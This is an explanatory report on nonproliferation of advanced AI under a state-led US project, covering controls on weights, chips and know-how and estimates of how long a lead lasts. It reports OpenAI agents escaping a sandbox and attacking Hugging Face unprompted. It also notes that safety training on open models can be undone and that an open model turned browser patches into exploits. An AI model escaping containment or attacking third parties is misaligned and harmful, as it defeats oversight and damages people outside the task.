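# Nonproliferation of advanced AI under a state-led development project: what controls on models, computing power and know-how would require

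## What a state-led AI project would try to keep from others

Nonproliferation means preventing or delaying the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who lack it. The word comes from nuclear policy, where governments have long tried to limit the number of states with atomic weapons and keep those weapons from terrorists. In recent years some researchers and officials have applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI models to become so useful for attacking computer networks, making biological weapons or speeding up research that no government could let them circulate freely. Some of them also expect a government to respond by taking over the most advanced development.

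A state-led AI project is an effort, owned, directed or closely controlled by a government, to build the most advanced AI, whether or not companies do the work. The best-known proposals concern the United States, which had no publicly known project of this kind in early December 2026. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built its leading models and sold access to them. A government that took over this work would have to build better models while keeping them from rival states, terrorists, criminals and developers outside the project.

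### What a model consists of

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers produce the weights by training. They start with random numbers, run huge quantities of text, code and other data through the model, and after each batch adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Further training favours useful answers and completed tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer a single question or to work through a long task as an "agent" that writes code and operates other programs. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

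Compute means the chips and chip time that training and inference use. Specialists measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that the chips perform. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the rule ended when his order was reversed in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). To estimate the scale of such a run, suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40 per cent of this. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) one chip then performs about 3 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 takes some 32,000 chips. A cluster of that size costs a great deal, draws a lot of power and is hard to hide, which is why governments look to chips as something they can control.

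Know-how covers the methods, code, data recipes and practical experience that a team needs to train a frontier model. Engineers can write some of it down. The written parts that are not public are algorithmic secrets, such as a better training method or the proportions in which to mix the data. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to recognise early that a training run is going wrong. A team with know-how and compute can train the next model as well as the current one, whereas a thief who takes weights gets only one model as it stood on the day of the theft.

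Capabilities also spread without theft. A developer may publish an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. A competitor may also use distillation, in which it asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities.

### The forms that a project could take

The idea of a state-led project reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in every cognitive field. He called this a description of what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it. Much of his reasoning was about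 security. He argued that China could steal the weights and algorithmic breakthroughs of private laboratories, and that only the state could supply the vetting, guarded sites and intelligence support to prevent this. He also wanted the United States to create a nonproliferation regime, and enforce it if necessary, so that Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups could not use superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to develop new weapons.

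In the same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse). That wording covers speed but not what the government should do once it has the capability and others want it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts instead from espionage, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, but it has become one of the main arguments for state involvement.

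In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, oppose a state-led project and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. In their "US National Project" scenario, the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The first difficulties they list are keeping a lead over other countries and keeping advanced capabilities from terrorists. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low under such a project, compared with high under today's light regulation. But they rate the project's risks of loss of control over the AI, war, and a lasting, harmful political order as high. These ratings are judgements that aren't based on measurement. Still, the low rating for misuse carries some weight because Barnett and Scher think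 the project is unacceptably dangerous overall.

A state-led project could take several forms. The lightest is a contractor model, in which the government pays, sets requirements and imposes security rules, while the company keeps its staff, its buildings and probably its other customers. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A public-private partnership, such as a joint venture between the large cloud providers, the AI laboratories and the government, would go further. A single merged developer would put the leading laboratories under one management. Aschenbrenner thinks they might agree to this more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and he imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location. Under full nationalisation, the state would own the companies and employ the researchers. Aschenbrenner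 considers this possible but unnecessary. Ackerman demands it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while Adam Thierer rejects government control altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

A president might be able to move some way toward nationalisation without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which allows the executive to compel firms to accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. If the government used those powers to claim most of the available compute for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the effect would come close to nationalisation. She adds that lawyers disagree about how far the Act's powers extend in practice, especially without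 approval from Congress or the courts.

The project's form determines how many places hold the model weights and who is responsible for them. If the state contracted with several companies, each would keep copies of its models in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. A single merged developer would have fewer sites to guard and fewer people to vet, but everything worth stealing would be in one organisation. Engineers who declined to join or later resigned would still have much of the know-how.

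### What the United States had in late 2026

Neither of the two federal initiatives that sound like the beginning of such a project puts the government in charge of frontier models. President Trump started the older one on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). His administration called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*. The initiative applies AI to science. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets for work on energy, discovery science and national security.

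The funding supports this reading. In July 2026 the administration extended the mission to more than 15 agencies and announced a $5 billion federal commitment. In October eleven companies pledged a further $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion of it, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. These pledges give the state no control over the companies' models. In August the department had also invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, a name that does not suggest a policy of containment.

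The more recent initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not refer to the superhuman systems that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The Force coordinates federal agencies' work and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It does not build models. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period (until about mid-February 2027) for its recommendations, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

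One item on the agenda does concern nonproliferation. The members agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) The government cannot respond to a theft of model weights it has not heard about. The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require laboratories to report such incidents, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

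The surrounding arrangements are voluntary too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists a June 2026 scheme under which the government may examine frontier models before release, and a one-page accord of 29 September in which six technology companies promised audits and outside evaluations. Two later steps changed little. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department set up a task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November but left the office's programmes unchanged. On the range from contractor to nationalised industry, US frontier development as a whole had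 not yet reached the contractor model.

### Which capability, kept from whom, and for how long

A policy of keeping advanced AI from spreading can be planned or judged only if it specifies which capability the government wants to contain, which actors it wants to exclude, and how long the exclusion has to last.

Choosing which capabilities to withhold is difficult because a general model's capabilities cannot be cleanly separated. The same weights that help a company find flaws in its own software will help an intruder find them. A project can withhold a model entirely, or keep the weights and let outsiders use the model under restrictions, but if it hands over the weights, it cannot be sure it has held back the dangerous capabilities. It also does not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities sometimes surprise the developers. She proposes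 that the technical teams in a government project report to its leadership at fixed intervals, after every set increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for improvements in method), and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities. The reporting threshold should be well below the level at which the project would have to stop, so that the leadership has time to act.

As for the actors, they differ in what they already have:

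- A rival state may have its own researchers, chips and intelligence services. It can steal weights, and it can also reach the same capability by its own work, in which case denial buys time and nothing more.
- Allies may have similar skills and no hostile intent. The project is likely to need their help, for instance in controlling the supply of chips, and they will want something in return.
- Terrorists and criminals generally cannot train a frontier model. They depend on what others publish, sell, leak or fail to guard.
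- Domestic developers outside the project have chips and experienced staff, often including former colleagues of those inside. They are also the only group fully subject to the government's own laws.

No single control works against every actor. Limits on chip exports slow a rival state but do nothing about a criminal who opens an account with an American company under a false name. Identity checks on customers may stop that criminal, but not an intelligence service that copies the model's weights. A licensing law binds a developer in California but not one in Beijing. Guards and encryption protect a secret method from thieves, but they can't prevent a competent team from discovering it independently. Plans for nonproliferation often don't account for these differences, and a measure that looks weak against China may be quite effective against a small extremist group.

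Proposals are least precise about how long a lead the project needs. The lead is the time between the project's reaching a capability and another actor's reaching it, and the length a government needs depends on what it plans to do in that time. Aschenbrenner would use it to harden infrastructure and armed forces against new forms of hacking, and he allows that the leading developers might "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. A short delay can be useful for protecting software. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Anthropic at first shared its model Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted organisations, a small and deliberately temporary act of nonproliferation that let them repair weaknesses in their systems before others got the means to exploit them. If a model made it much easier to produce a pathogen, a lead of some months would achieve far less, because vaccines,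 detectors and stockpiles take longer to prepare than a software patch.

### How dangerous the capabilities are

People who argue for containment often cite three capabilities: cyber attack, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The evidence on cyber attack includes a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents in a "sandbox", an environment that should have had no connection to the outside. According to War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. It reports that they exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information they needed for their task. No human had told them to attack the company. The incident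 shows that frontier models can find and use a way into a technology firm's systems. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal with the same model could do, because these agents ran in large numbers on a frontier developer's computers, and few criminals could pay for that. A nonproliferation policy could therefore aim to restrict either model weights or the means to run them at scale.

For biological weapons, however, the best test found no clear evidence that older AI models help novices. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on novices' laboratory work, judged by the primary endpoint, the main measure researchers choose in advance. The trial could have missed a small effect, and later models have surpassed those it tested, so it cannot settle what a model of late 2026 would contribute. It does count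 against any confident claim that chatbots had already turned laymen into weapon-makers by 2025. The argument for caution rests mainly on the size of the possible harm and the weakness of defence. Barnett and Scher consider biological weapons much easier to make than to defend against, and they expect open release of highly capable models to increase the danger. Neither claim depends on showing that today's models are already capable enough, which helps a precautionary argument but would be a weakness if the government had to justify restrictions in court.

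Automating AI research hurts nobody directly, but a project whose models could do the work of its researchers might improve those models faster than any competitor, and an outsider who obtained such a model could use it to catch up in everything else. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This is only a forecast, and it comes from an executive of a competing company. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a model in internal use, which the public has never seen, may already be worth stealing or misusing. That matters even if the forecast proves only partly right, because controls that begin on the day of release would come too late for such a model.

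Each capability also raises concern about different actors. Strong states already have hackers, so better cyber tools help criminals and weaker states most. A biological weapon of uncertain effect would appeal more to a terrorist group than to a government that fears retaliation. Automated research is of little use without a large stock of chips, which rival states and the big domestic developers have.

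### Weights and fissile material

Nearly all of this discussion draws on a comparison with nuclear weapons. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Nuclear nonproliferation has a physical bottleneck in fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. This material is scarce and takes large plants to produce, and inspectors can weigh it and check the result against the operator's records. Anyone planning nonproliferation for AI has to ask whether it has a similar bottleneck.

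| | Can inspectors count it? | Can a holder copy it? | Can the owner get it back? | Can the owner destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | No; more of it requires more production | Yes, and the thief then has none | It can be made unusable for weapons, at some cost |
| Model weights | Only the copies that the owner knows about | Yes, at almost no cost | No; other copies may remain | Only the known copies |
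| Know-how | No | Yes, by teaching or changing jobs | No | No |
| Advanced chips | Largely, with the makers' sales records | Only with a chip factory | In principle | Yes |

Of the items in the table, weights present the main difficulty. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 15 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Even if the police seize the thief's computer, they cannot show that no other copy exists. Chips are much more like fissile material because they are physical, expensive and made in few factories, so proposals to control AI tend to become proposals to control chips.

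Besides the ease of copying, critics of the nuclear analogy point to differences in how the technologies are controlled. A commentary in War on the Rocks compares them on what the Pentagon calls surety, the requirement that nuclear weapons be safe, secure and under positive control. The armed forces keep the weapons in military custody and fit them with systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, depend on distributing their product quickly and widely, and the commentary quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a general capability. An elected president, whom Congress can impeach, decides on nuclear use, whereas executives who answer to investors decide whether to release a model. The commentary concludes that surety is much harder for AI, because plutonium stays in storage unless someone moves it, while OpenAI's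 agents got out of their sandbox on their own.

A supporter of a state-led project could accept most of this and reply that it describes the private industry the project would replace. A government could end wide distribution and put an official in charge of release, but civilians would then lose the use of the most capable models, at least for a time. Aschenbrenner expects civilian use to return once the danger has passed, as nuclear power stations followed the bomb and the Boeing 707 followed the bombers. These precedents support his case less than he supposes, because the state could release the civilian technology and keep the military version. Low-enriched reactor fuel will not explode as a bomb, and an airliner has no bomb bay. With a general AI model, the civilian and military versions may be the same file, separated by safeguards on its use.

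The comparison with plutonium is too pessimistic in one respect. Plutonium stolen today will still be usable in a bomb in fifty years. Stolen weights also keep working, but they become less valuable to a rival as newer models appear, and a defence prepared with a later model may weaken an attack that relies on an earlier one. This helps a project only if it keeps improving faster than those it wants to exclude.

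## How long a lead can last when others keep developing

A government that wants to keep a capability from others can try to deny it to them permanently or delay when they get it. Nuclear policy has sometimes achieved denial, because a state with no reactor or enrichment plant gets no closer to a bomb by waiting. In AI, better methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability each year, so a developer shut out of the frontier can eventually reach that ability with the chips it already has. A government also could not confirm that denial had worked, since a theft of weights can go unnoticed.

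Delay is easier to measure, because researchers can give the same tests to two developers' models and count the months between when each reached a given score. Planners can then ask how many months a control adds and whether defenders could finish their work in that time. Against a small criminal group, a five-year delay may be as good as denial if someone has fixed the vulnerable software by then.

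An outsider can gain a capability by stealing the model's weights, hiring an employee who brings the know-how, distilling a model it has access to, using an equivalent open-weight model from another developer, or training its own with its own methods and compute. The lead over any one outsider ends when the first of these routes succeeds, so stronger controls on slower routes don't extend it. If a rival state can train an equivalent model in two years, security that would keep its spies out for ten years gives the project no more time than security that would keep them out for two. Chip controls that stretch the rival's own development from two years to five also add no time if its intelligence service copies the weights in the third month.

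Spending to slow one route is pointless only where another is clearly faster. In practice a government would have to guess how long each route takes, so it can be worth slowing more than one. Suppose that the rival has an even chance of stealing the weights after six months and otherwise never will, and that its own development takes two years. The expected lead is 15 months (half of six plus half of 24). Preventing the theft would raise this to 24 months, while chip controls that delayed the rival's own work by a year would raise it to 21.

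The fastest route also depends on the actor. An extremist group that cannot train a frontier model has to wait for someone else's. A large state can use all the routes at once, and they reinforce one another. For example, an engineer who changes employers may reduce the compute her new employer needs, even though she takes no model with her.

### Catching up by independent development

A short formula gives a first estimate of how long independent development takes. Suppose that the project trained its model with compute C and that a follower can put compute F into a single training run. Each year, better methods and data divide the compute needed for that level of ability by a factor r, while the follower's own compute grows by a factor g. After t years the follower needs C / r^t and has F × g^t. It catches up when the two are equal, which means that (r × g)^t = C/F. Taking logarithms gives:

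t = ln(C/F) / (ln r + ln g)

Suppose a project has 200 times the follower's compute. If the project used 32,000 chips for 90 days, roughly what a run of 10^26 FLOP requires, the follower would have about 160 of the same chips. If the follower never gets more chips (g = 1), it catches up after about 4.8 years when r is 3, 3.0 years when r is 6, and 1.3 years when r is 60. Published estimates of r span this range.

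| Follower's position | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/200 of the project's compute, no growth | 4.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/200, doubling every year | 3.0 years | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 1/10, no growth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 1/10, doubling every year | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the compute ratio, large changes in compute change the length of the lead only modestly. Halving the follower's compute adds between seven and eight months to the lead if r is 3, but only two months if r is 60. A follower with a flat budget also gains from cheaper hardware, as long as it can buy chips freely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a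 year, which would shorten the 4.8 years to 3.9.

The formula leaves out factors that would slow a follower down. It assumes the follower has the engineers and data to use the best available methods, and it excludes the months needed to build a data centre and complete the run. But it also assumes the project wasted no compute. If the project did waste some, the follower would need less compute to catch up.

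One real case suggests that the formula's omissions can work in the follower's favour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the abilities and training compute of AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. It estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's capability index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. For a compute ratio of 11, the formula gives a lead of 2.2 years at r = 3 and about seven months even at r = 60. It seems more likely that the formula leaves out part of what happened than that the compute requirement is falling fast enough to explain the result, because Moonshot had been developing its own methods long before GPT-5 appeared and OpenAI may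 have used more compute than it needed. A project would be unwise to treat the formula's answer as a guaranteed minimum lead.

### Why estimates of the rate differ

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests to place models on a single scale of capability, and its main method gives a factor of 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or about 60, depending on how one averages the same data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The follower with a 200th of the compute would need 7.6 years at a factor of 2,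 or 1.4 years at a factor of 50.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, the later stage of training, which now includes teaching a model to reason at length. MIRI included it and deliberately measured catch-up, meaning how quickly somebody can reproduce a known ability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and may be able to generate training data with a model that has already reached it. Catch-up is what matters for nonproliferation, which is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously despite their faults.

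For each level of test score, MIRI's method finds the models that set successive records for low training compute and fits a line through them. Some lines rest on only two or three models, and the estimated yearly fall in the compute needed ranges from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion beneath *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that such a spread showed the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on a few models whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. When the author removed the two main suspects, the higher estimate fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the second objection and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year at one level of test score, but warned that such scores overstate real progress. Developers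 tune newer models to well-known tests, and some of the questions leak into the training data.

Statistical models of progress have a different weakness. They typically assume, falsely, that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the results substantially in either direction, and Epoch AI accepts that one of its own authors' estimates might be far too high as a result.

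*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a deeper problem with treating r as a single number. It finds that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The paper extrapolates this pattern and attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, much of the measured progress came from developers building bigger models, and a follower limited to a small cluster would benefit less. That would help a government relying on chip controls. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the main conclusion depends on extending the trend to runs 100,000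 times larger.

Estimates of progress from better methods alone agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports similar rates for image classification and for the cost of running language models, after subtracting the effect of better hardware. A reasonable reading is that methods alone improve about threefold a year, and that a follower who can also learn from stronger models improves faster, perhaps tenfold. The evidence for the tenfold figure is much weaker.

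### What secrecy and automated research would change

All these estimates describe a period in which developers published some of their research and sold access to their best models. A state-led project could do neither. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, noted that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They concluded that new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change companies. If the project published nothing, its followers would have to rely on what they discovered themselves or learned from one another. If that reduced r from 6 to 3, the lead over a follower with a 200th of the compute would grow from 3.0 years to 4.8. However, nobody has measured how much of r depends on the leader's publications,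 and followers outside the project's jurisdiction could still publish their own research.

Automated research could push r the other way, depending on who has it. If the project kept its models' discoveries secret, its own efficiency would rise, but a follower's r would not rise until the follower had a model able to do the same work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that such a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, on far fewer chips than its training required.

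Epoch AI doubts the most extreme versions of this. If many improvements only help in large training runs, automated researchers would soon run short of compute to test and use their ideas. It still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research. At that rate, the formula puts even the follower with a 200th of the compute less than six months behind, and the time needed for the training run would start to matter more than r.

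### When a constant lead is not enough

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more actors afford to train a model with a given ability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect gives everyone, including the leader, a better model for the same money. A large developer can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even as small companies and then individuals gain the abilities it had some years earlier.

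They also expected the largest developers to increase their advantage for some time, because those developers were raising their spending fastest. But their advantage over the best open-weight developers has hardly grown. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026.

A constant lead protects against some kinds of harm but not others. In a contest between two fighter pilots or two trading programs, the outcome depends on which is better, so a permanent advantage is enough. But a pathogen is just as deadly if the project has since built a better model. Suppose that models become dangerous at the level which a training run of 10^26 FLOP reaches today. If the number of chips needed to reach that level falls threefold each year, it takes about 1,200 chips after three years and 130 after five. If the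 number falls tenfold each year, it takes 32 chips after three years, which a small company could rent. The project could keep its lead while hundreds of other organisations had the capability it set out to contain. Barnett thinks that controls on compute would probably become unworkable at some point if progress continued, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. It is unknown whether the compute requirement can fall that far.

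Cyberattacks fall between these cases. A leader with better models can find weaknesses in software before attackers with older models do, but users then have to install the repairs. A report in Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026, in which Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with that model does not need to match the defender's ability to find flaws, because the published fix shows where the flaw is. A longer lead would help here only if software companies delivered repairs faster.

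The leader's advantage can also shrink where performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. If a harmful task has such a ceiling, a leader who reaches it gains nothing from more compute, while each improvement in efficiency brings others closer. A better model may not supply a defence either. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. For such capabilities, the lead mainly gives the leader time to restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

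### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights immediately ends the lead over everyone who can run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets out the reasons. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, block those who misuse it, fix its safeguards and withdraw it if necessary. Release permanently removes these options, because anyone can copy the model, pass it on and run it out of the developer's sight. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but users who have the weights can often undo this training. AISI rarely had to undo it in its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

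Users do not need much hardware either. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few of them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. A terrorist group that could never train such a model could therefore use one soon after it is published.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it identified the best open-weight model available and looked back for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. This method counts statistical ties as catching up. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright.

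The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers have not seen, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests could overstate the gap if the researchers running them use outside hosting companies whose versions of the open models perform worse than the originals.

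AISI compared open and closed models on cyber attack. On 70 short tasks that each tested one skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. On one, a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network comparison weaker evidence because the test included few networks. None of the networks had defenders trying to stop the attack, as a well-protected company would. The results also cannot show whether open models will soon repeat the large advance that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026.

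Other measurements agree on the gap's order of magnitude but not on whether it is closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attack when it appeared, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. Low prices matter for nonproliferation because an attacker can partly make up for a lack of skill with more attempts.

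The measured gap of four to seven months shows how quickly well-funded developers follow when the leader publishes little about its methods and guards only the weights. It is not a forecast of a state-led project's lead, because the measurements compare open models with closed models that companies had released. A project could keep its best model secret and prevent others from training on its answers, and both would tend to lengthen the gap.

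Most of the leading open developers are Chinese. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight model in spring 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 152 points, and earlier models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek scored between 146 and 148. Developers in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored only 141. An American law against open release would stop American companies from publishing a model better than the Chinese ones, and a project would need at least that to protect a lead. Banning weaker American models would not help protect it, since users could download a better Chinese model. The US government could forbid Americans to host or use foreign models, but that would mainly restrict law-abiding users and would not stop a criminal with a private copy.

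A government that suppressed open-weight models would give up real benefits. According to AISI, organisations can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI also says that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, is possible only with access to the weights. Open models are also used for defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a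 week and a hospital cannot.

The arguments for and against releasing models openly both have merit, and which is stronger depends on what the model can do. The case for openness is strong for the great majority of models, because they give an attacker little that he could not already get. It is weakest for a model that helps make a biological weapon, because one user could do immense harm and defenders gain little from having the same model. For models that help with cyberattacks, the strength of the case depends on how quickly defenders can use what they learn. A rule based on a model's tested capabilities would therefore make more sense than a general ban, although a government would have to apply it before release and would sometimes miss a dangerous ability. The United States had not adopted such a rule in 2026. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for examining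 frontier models did not cover open ones.

### Which losses of control a government could reverse

Since release cannot be undone, the order in which a government acts matters. In August 2026 Barnett, who had earlier written *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher, examined 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI, and judged how far each could be reversed. His analysis concerned an international agreement to stop large training runs. A national project has a different aim but would depend on many of the same conditions.

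| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new training paradigms or gains from running models for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; effective training across many small sites; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
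| Reversible | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international inspection; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are open to dispute. For instance, a state that refuses inspections for ten years may have done irreversible things in that time. The general pattern is still convincing. Governments can change their policies, rebuild their institutions and, with enough effort, find many of the chips, but they cannot recall a method or a file that has spread.

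Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model covers any model that could do catastrophic harm, substantially help build one that could, or be modified to do either. Many supporters of a state-led project want it to build this kind of model, so the project's success would belong in the first row of the table. Barnett advises governments not to train such models, since controlling training is much easier than controlling everyone who might run the trained model.

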